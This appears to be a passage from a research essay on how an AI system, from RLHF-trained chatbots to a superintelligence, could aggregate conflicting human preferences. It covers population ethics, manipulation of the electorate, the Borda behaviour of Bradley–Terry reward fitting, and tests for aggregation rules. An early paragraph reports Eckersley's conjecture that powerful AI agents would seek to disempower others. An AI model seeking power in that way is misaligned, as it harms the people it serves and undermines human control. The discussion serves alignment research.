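Every possible ranking violates at least one of the four conditions. If we assign probabilities to the rankings, the chances of violating each condition therefore add up to at least 100 per cent, so at least one of them must be 25 per cent or more. For a cycle with m steps, Eckersley's lower bound is 1/m.

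An undecided system could do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random or look for an option that is clearly better, but Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing also determines who will exist, and a human supervisor may be just as undecided. If the system instead acts on probabilities, making one comparison at a time with 75 per cent confidence in each of the four steps, it could move from 10 billion people at 100 to the huge population at 0.2 and then back again, like the majority voting on W, X and Y.

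Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will nearly always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of goals. He doesn't prove either claim. A system with uncertain objectives might still seek power to keep its options open or to gain time to resolve its uncertainty.

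### Who counts

A population rule scores how well lives go, but a system built on preferences also needs a rule for whose preferences to consult. The beings whose lives count need not be the same as those whose preferences are consulted. For example, a system could be designed to give weight to a cow's welfare without consulting the cow's preferences on wider questions such as space travel.

Consulting everyone alive now is the simplest choice, but it leaves out the people who may live during the few billion years that the Earth should stay habitable. Baum notes that people usually care less about future generations than about their own. Eckersley warns that pooling the preferences of existing people could make the present generation a dictator over later ones.

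Nobody can ask future people what they want. Baum suggests that proxies could speak for them, as in some proposals for reforming democracy, but somebody must then choose the proxies and decide how to measure their views. The problem is also circular because the system's choices determine who the future people will be. If the system consulted the people each plan would create, it could make almost any plan popular by creating people who like it.

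With animals, the system could observe behaviour and scan brains, but its designers would have to interpret the results without knowing what it is like to be a cow. In Baum's example, factory-farm robots that learned their values only from people might treat livestock even worse than human workers do, while robots that also learned from the animals might improve conditions or set them free. The specifier would need a neutral level for animals too. If farmed chickens' lives are below it, most of the rules in the table favour breeding fewer, and if their lives are above it, the total rule can favour breeding more.

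Digital minds would be easier to examine than people, since the system might be able to work out their values from their code. But in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that such minds could multiply very quickly and might gain far more than people from the same resources. A rule that added up welfare could then give them almost everything, as with Nozick's utility monster.

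Baum reports Yampolskiy's proposal not to build AI systems that would deserve a say. This might mean giving up some of the most capable and useful systems. If people built them anyway, Baum thinks excluding them only because they might outvote humans would arguably be unjust, and he compares this to the exclusion of the black majority under apartheid.

### Copying, killing and changing minds

If a rule gives weight to everyone in a group, people can gain by changing who is in it. At λ = 1, W beats X by 1.5 to 1.45. If Ben is a digital mind and copies himself once, X wins by 2.45 to 2. Ranking the plans by average utility instead of total utility gives the same result. If λ were 1.2 and Ben had not copied himself, X would win, but Ana could get W by killing Ben.

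Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes a larger version of that murder. One country builds a superintelligence that will follow the values of everyone alive. Another invests in weapons and kills everyone in the first country, so the system follows the survivors' values. Past genocides of Indigenous peoples have a similar effect. These peoples tend to value nature and future generations more highly than other populations do, so those values get less weight when only people alive today are counted.

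People can also change their opponents' values, through schools and arguments or through forced assimilation. Baum regards ethics education as a good way to do this and cultural genocide as a terrible one. He argues that society's combined values cannot be the standard for distinguishing good ways from bad, just as they cannot be the standard for deciding who counts.

People can even change themselves to influence the result. Demski notes that if nobody can misreport preferences under range normalisation, people have a reason to make their real preferences more extreme. A reader of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* imagined someone who secretly modifies his own mind in advance so that he becomes a utility monster only if the system rewards utility monsters. Reading his preferences accurately would not expose the trick, because they would be sincere.

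The specifier could try several safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Count people alive when the system starts, with the preferences they have then | Gains from later copying, killing or conversion | A race to do these things first |
| Count people alive on a date already past | Gains from adding people or killing those on the list | The exclusion of everyone born since, and the conversion of people on the list |
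| Count everyone who has ever lived | Gains from killing | Guesswork about the dead, and gains from creating people |
| Divide one vote among a mind's copies | Gains from exact copying | Slightly altered copies, and copies that come to disagree |
| Give less weight to people who manipulate the count | Some deliberate cheating | The need for an agreed definition of cheating |
| Let a fixed standard, such as total happiness, limit what preferences can decide | The worst results of manipulated preferences | Gains from making minds that are easily made happy |

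The post's author on Harsanyi's theorem dropped the idea of counting people at launch and tentatively suggested counting them at the date of the discussion, or over a period around it. A reader preferred to count everyone who had ever lived. He expected former supporters of slavery to reject it once the system had extrapolated their views, but the enslaved would then depend on that prediction being right.

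Baum suggests a mixed system that mainly maximises total happiness but follows people's preferences where doing so reduces happiness only slightly. This would give the heretic some protection if someone converted a population to hating her. But maximising total happiness also leads to the repugnant conclusion, and Baum acknowledges that people could manipulate such a system by changing minds' capacity for experience.

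Fixing the list of people whose preferences count as of a past date seems the best defence against copying and killing, as long as the system also uses evidence of what people wanted before anyone had a reason to change it. But anyone born later would have no vote and would need proxies or a guaranteed minimum standard of life. Such a minimum could protect people who will exist, but it wouldn't determine how many should. The people on the list would have to decide that, and if they find all four of Arrhenius's conditions convincing, their answers will contradict one another.

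## How present AI training aggregates preferences, and how to test it

Developers of language models already combine the conflicting judgements of thousands of people, and researchers have worked out which voting rule the standard method resembles.

### From pairwise judgements to a policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person, called an annotator, picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. They then tune the language model to produce answers with high scores. The tuned model is a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to each prompt.

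The usual fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator prefers answer y to answer z with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be picked, and an option that leads by 1.1 has a 75 per cent chance. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed picks most probable. The model treats all annotators as one noisy judge, so if 60 per cent of people prefer W to X, that judge picks W 60 per cent of the time.

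Tuning maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developers tune.

### Why the standard fit is a Borda count

Suppose the developers have unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score they like. Halpern sets out a short proof that the fitted scores then rank answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score, in this setting, is the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn rival. If the model predicts fewer wins for y than y really gets, raising r(y) improves the fit. At the best fit, predicted and actual wins therefore match:

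average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z).

The right side is the Borda score. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward.

This can differ from majority rule. Suppose three of five annotators rank three answers in the order W, X, Y, and the other two rank them X, Y, W.

| | Against W | Against X | Against Y | Average |
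|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| X | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Y | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

W beats each of the others by a majority, but X has the highest Borda score. If we set Y's reward at 0, the fit gives W about 1.24 and X about 1.55. It therefore predicts that 42 per cent of people will prefer W to X, when 60 per cent do. If the original model was equally likely to give each answer, tuning with β = 1 produces X 51 per cent of the time and W 38 per cent. With β = 5 the figures are 82 and 18 per cent, so stronger tuning turns a small lead in reward into a large lead in how often the model gives X.

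Many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, treating the minority's votes as noise. This changes the voting rule, because the fit then ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win, which puts W first.

Borda scores favour answers that few people dislike. X is nobody's last choice, while W is the last choice of two people in five. Critics object that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

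### Copies of an answer

The standard fit also depends on which answers are in the comparison set. With only W and X, it ranks W first. Adding Y, which all five annotators think is worse than X, puts X first. Adding paraphrases of W can then reverse the order again. If the set contains four versions of W that people find equally good, each version's average is 54 per cent and X's is 52 per cent, so W ranks first again, although no annotator has changed her mind.

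Language models often produce paraphrases, and how many versions of an answer appear depends partly on how the developers sample. Developers can merge exact copies, but near-copies are harder to handle. Halpern describes a remedy by Procaccia and co-authors, which weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it. Four versions of W would then share roughly the weight of one. Procaccia and co-authors proved that a fit weighted this way, with a small penalty on large scores, is stable when near-copies are added, as long as people's preferences change smoothly between similar answers. But somebody must define the distance between answers, and two answers that differ by one word can recommend opposite things.

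### When everyone agrees and the reward model does not

If everybody prefers one answer to another, an unrestricted fit never ranks the preferred answer lower. A real reward model may lack this guarantee, because it has to score answers it has never seen and so must calculate scores from their features. In 2024 Luise Ge and co-authors proved that a reward that is a weighted sum of features can rank two answers in the opposite order from every annotator.

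Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show how this happens with a single annotator. Suppose she values an answer at 0.1 times its first feature plus its second. Answers a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01) are then worth 0.1, 0 and 0.009 to her, so she ranks them a, c, b. Suppose also that the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1. The fit depends mostly on scoring a well above b and c, and a differs from them mainly in the first feature, so that feature gets nearly all the weight. Answer c then scores about −0.01 and falls below b. With several annotators, this can happen without an explicit limit on the weights, because their disagreements already penalise large gaps between scores.

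A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily prevent this failure. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can still occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and suitable limits on its parameters. They also show that unanimity holds for rewards that are weighted sums of features if the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in the feature space and the two answers in every comparison are the same distance apart. Even then, the fitted reward can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

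These proofs show that failures exist by using answers chosen to cause them, so they don't show how often reward models fail in practice. Thousands of annotators rarely agree perfectly anyway, but perfect agreement is more common when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in some training methods. In that setting, the theorem means that an answer could earn a higher reward than another despite being both less helpful and more toxic.

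### What comparisons hide about strength

Even a perfect fit to people's choices leaves out how strongly they prefer one option to another. Suppose the three annotators who favour W give W, X and Y utilities of 1, 0.45 and 0, and the other two give them 0, 1 and 0.5. With equal weights, X has a higher total than W, by 3.35 to 3. If the three valued X at 0.3 instead, W would win by 3 to 2.9. The rankings are identical in the two cases, so no rule that uses only rankings can pick the option with the higher total both times.

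Distortion measures how costly this can be. It is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the rule picks, in the worst case consistent with the data. Halpern reports bounds that Paul Gölz and co-authors proved under these assumptions:

- Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale.
- A person prefers y to z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))), where u is her utility and η measures how reliably she picks the answer she values more.
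- There are at least three answers, and tuning carries no penalty for moving away from the original model.

| Rule | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Standard fit, tuned until it always gives the Borda winner | At least about η, and at most a constant times η² |
| Any rule, if each annotator makes one comparison | At least about η/2 |
| Maximal lottery | At most about η/2 |

The entries with "about" hold for large η. They mean that in the worst case, a standard fit with η = 20 could deliver roughly a twentieth of the achievable average utility or less. More reliable annotators make the problem worse because their vote shares carry less information about how strong a preference is. At η = 1, an advantage of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of comparisons and an advantage of 1 wins 73 per cent. At η = 20, the figures are 98 per cent and almost 100 per cent, so a mild preference looks almost the same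 as an overwhelming one.

The common scale means that somebody has already decided how to weigh one person's utility against another's. Rules that favour equality face a further obstacle because a single comparison per person doesn't show how strong preferences are. A population that is indifferent between two answers and one that is split between strong opposite preferences both divide 50–50. Two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, and response times may also carry information about strength.

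### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't fit a reward at all. Its name comes from the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, and it has no connection with Nash's bargaining solution. Two policies each produce an answer, and a policy's payoff is the share of people who prefer its answer. Training looks for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

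maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

In practice, developers approach this by having a model compete against versions of itself.

For one prompt with a finite list of answers, the solution is what voting theory calls a maximal lottery, a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats on average. In the cycle among Ana, Ben and Cara, it gives plans W, X and Y a one-third chance each, and no plan wins more than half the votes against it on average. A reward model must score one of the three highest or score a tie, so it cannot represent the cycle.

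The maximal lottery reaches the lower limit in the distortion table, so no rule that uses only such anonymous comparisons has a better worst case. When developers penalise distance from the original model, a version of the guarantee still holds, but only relative to policies that stay at least as close to that model. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the outcome, but adding near-copies can, however similar they are.

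This guarantee covers average utility and doesn't protect minorities. With the five annotators, W beats both alternatives, so the lottery picks W every time and the two people who rank it last always get their last choice. This is a simple form of majority tyranny, and a majority of 51 per cent would be enough to produce it.

### Tests on people's choices

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of rule for combining preferences, using four datasets of real choices. People had chosen which patient should receive a kidney, which group should receive donated food, whom a self-driving car should spare, and which of two chatbot answers was better. The researchers estimated each person's utility function from that person's own choices, then calculated how everyone would fare under each kind of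 rule: maximizing total utility, RLHF on pooled choices, random dictatorship (deciding each question as a randomly drawn person would), and maximizing total utility while guaranteeing each person a minimum.

The baseline for each person's welfare was a coin toss between the two options. Under each of the three rules without a floor, some of the 2,387 people who had judged chatbot answers did worse than this baseline. These were people whose preferences ran against the model's choices. A floor removed the losses below it but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of that reduction came from protecting a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet, which substantially reduced everybody else's welfare.

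| Choices about | Correct predictions of held-out choices | Average majority margin | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Reliability of person-to-person effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 88% | 0.66 | 15.7% | 0.90 |
| Donated food | 80% | 0.52 | 31.0% | 0.46 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 0.41 | 41.8% | 0.08 |
| Chatbot answers | 75% | 0.60 | 26.0% | 0.39 |

Random dictatorship lost least on questions with the largest majority margin, which is the gap between the shares of people on the two sides. In theory its loss has no limit, because it can favor a majority that hardly cares over a few people with very strong preferences, but that pattern did not occur in these data.

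The last column concerns the more detailed question of how much including one person's data helps or harms another. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated these effects separately from two random halves of each person's choices and measured the correlation between the results. The kidney estimates are reliable, but those for self-driving cars are almost entirely noise and can't be used to determine whose data harms others. Even the kidney respondents changed their answers on 6.9 per cent of repeated questions.

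Comparing these people's welfare also required an exchange rate. In a Bradley–Terry fit, someone who chooses more consistently gets larger utilities, and a difference of 1.1 means she picks the option with the higher utility 75 per cent of the time. Adding up such utilities is very close to Edgeworth's rule of counting noticeable steps and has the same weaknesses. It also rewards exaggeration. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under pooled RLHF an annotator gains by answering as if her preferences were stronger than they are, unless annotators choose without randomness.

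Other researchers try to preserve disagreement instead of resolving it. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) trained several reward models together so that the share of models preferring an answer would match the share of people who do. On four datasets, groups of two to four models matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single model could if it had to pick one answer from each pair. Such a model can only predict a share of 0 or 1, so its squared error is at least 0.16 when people split 60–40. A single model that reports probabilities could also express a 60–40 split, so the result is less surprising than it seems. One of the four datasets used scores from AI models in place of human votes.

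The matching models need not correspond to real groups of people. If 60 per cent of people say yes to each of two questions, anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent could have said yes to both, and the vote shares don't show how many did. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers, letting them choose a model, or picking a model at random for each request.

The choice of whom to ask can also favour some people before any aggregation begins. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied a setting in which an AI system guesses most people's preferences and developers can collect true answers for only some comparisons. Their method scores each person by how accurately the training data represent her, then adds up a curved function of those scores, much as a prioritarian rule does with welfare. With true answers for 20 per cent of comparisons, it achieved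 75 to 86 per cent of the average improvement expected from true answers for all of them.

When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a chosen tenth of the population, that group received over a third of the questions. The data represented its members more accurately, but because the budget was limited, accuracy fell on average and for the worst-represented people. Giving extra priority to badly represented people partly reversed these losses. The experiments that trained a model used synthetic preferences, so we don't yet know whether the gains hold for real people.

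### Five checks for any aggregation rule

These failures suggest tests that a specifier can run on any candidate rule, using real preference data or a small invented case.

| Check | What failure looks like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Double one person's recorded utilities | The choice changes although nobody has learned anything new about her | A plain sum switches from W to X when Ben's scale runs from 0 to 2 |
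| Add an option that nobody would choose | Two of the old options change places | The standard fit ranks W above X until Y joins the list |
| Duplicate an option, first exactly and then with small changes | The ranking of different options changes | Four versions of W move it back above X |
| Shrink a minority without changing its members' preferences | Below some size, its members lose everything for moderate gains to others | See below |
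| Vary the exchange rate over every value the evidence allows | The choice changes within that range, but the system acts as if it were settled | Ana and Ben get W below λ = 1.1 and X above it |

For the fourth check, we can reuse the plans for 100 people. Plan A gives the majority 1 and the minority 0, while plan B gives the majority 0.55 and the minority 0.6. Maximising the sum of utilities selects plan B, which protects the minority, only if the minority makes up at least 43 per cent of the population. If we maximise the sum of square roots instead, the threshold falls to about 25 per cent. Requiring that everyone get at least 0.3 selects plan B even if the minority is one person.

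Failing a check is sometimes necessary to get another benefit. Range normalisation fails the second check, as the unused plan V showed, and Arrow's theorem implies that no rule using only people's separate preferences can pass every such test. The checks are most useful for finding out which desirable properties a rule lacks before anyone relies on it.

To run these checks, developers must record who made each judgement. With the usual pooled data, they can't rescale one person's judgements or reduce a minority's share. They should also run each check on separate halves of every person's answers, because a change no larger than the difference between the halves may be noise.

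### From chatbot answers to a superintelligence

A rule that does well in all these tests could still be a bad choice for a superintelligence. At worst, an annotator on the losing side gets a chatbot answer she likes less, so the data can't show how a rule behaves when someone's worst possible outcome is torture or death. Annotators can also read both answers before choosing, but nobody can inspect two possible futures for humanity that way.

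Chatbots answer millions of prompts, so a lottery can give each group its preferred answer some of the time, and different users can have different models. But a superintelligence may make some choices only once, for everybody. If it makes one of these choices using the lottery over Ana, Ben and Cara's plans and draws W, Ben and Cara have to live with a plan they both like less than Y.

These datasets also have a fixed list of annotators. None of the rules had to specify who should exist or what people are entitled to if they fail to agree, and no annotator could gain by copying himself. The answers probably did little to change what annotators wanted, whereas a superintelligence could change the preferences it is supposed to serve.

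Negative results about present training carry over to a superintelligence's goal better than positive ones. The Borda proof applies to any options, so a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to people's judgements about futures would have the same sensitivity to copies and unused options, and a superintelligence could generate any number of both.
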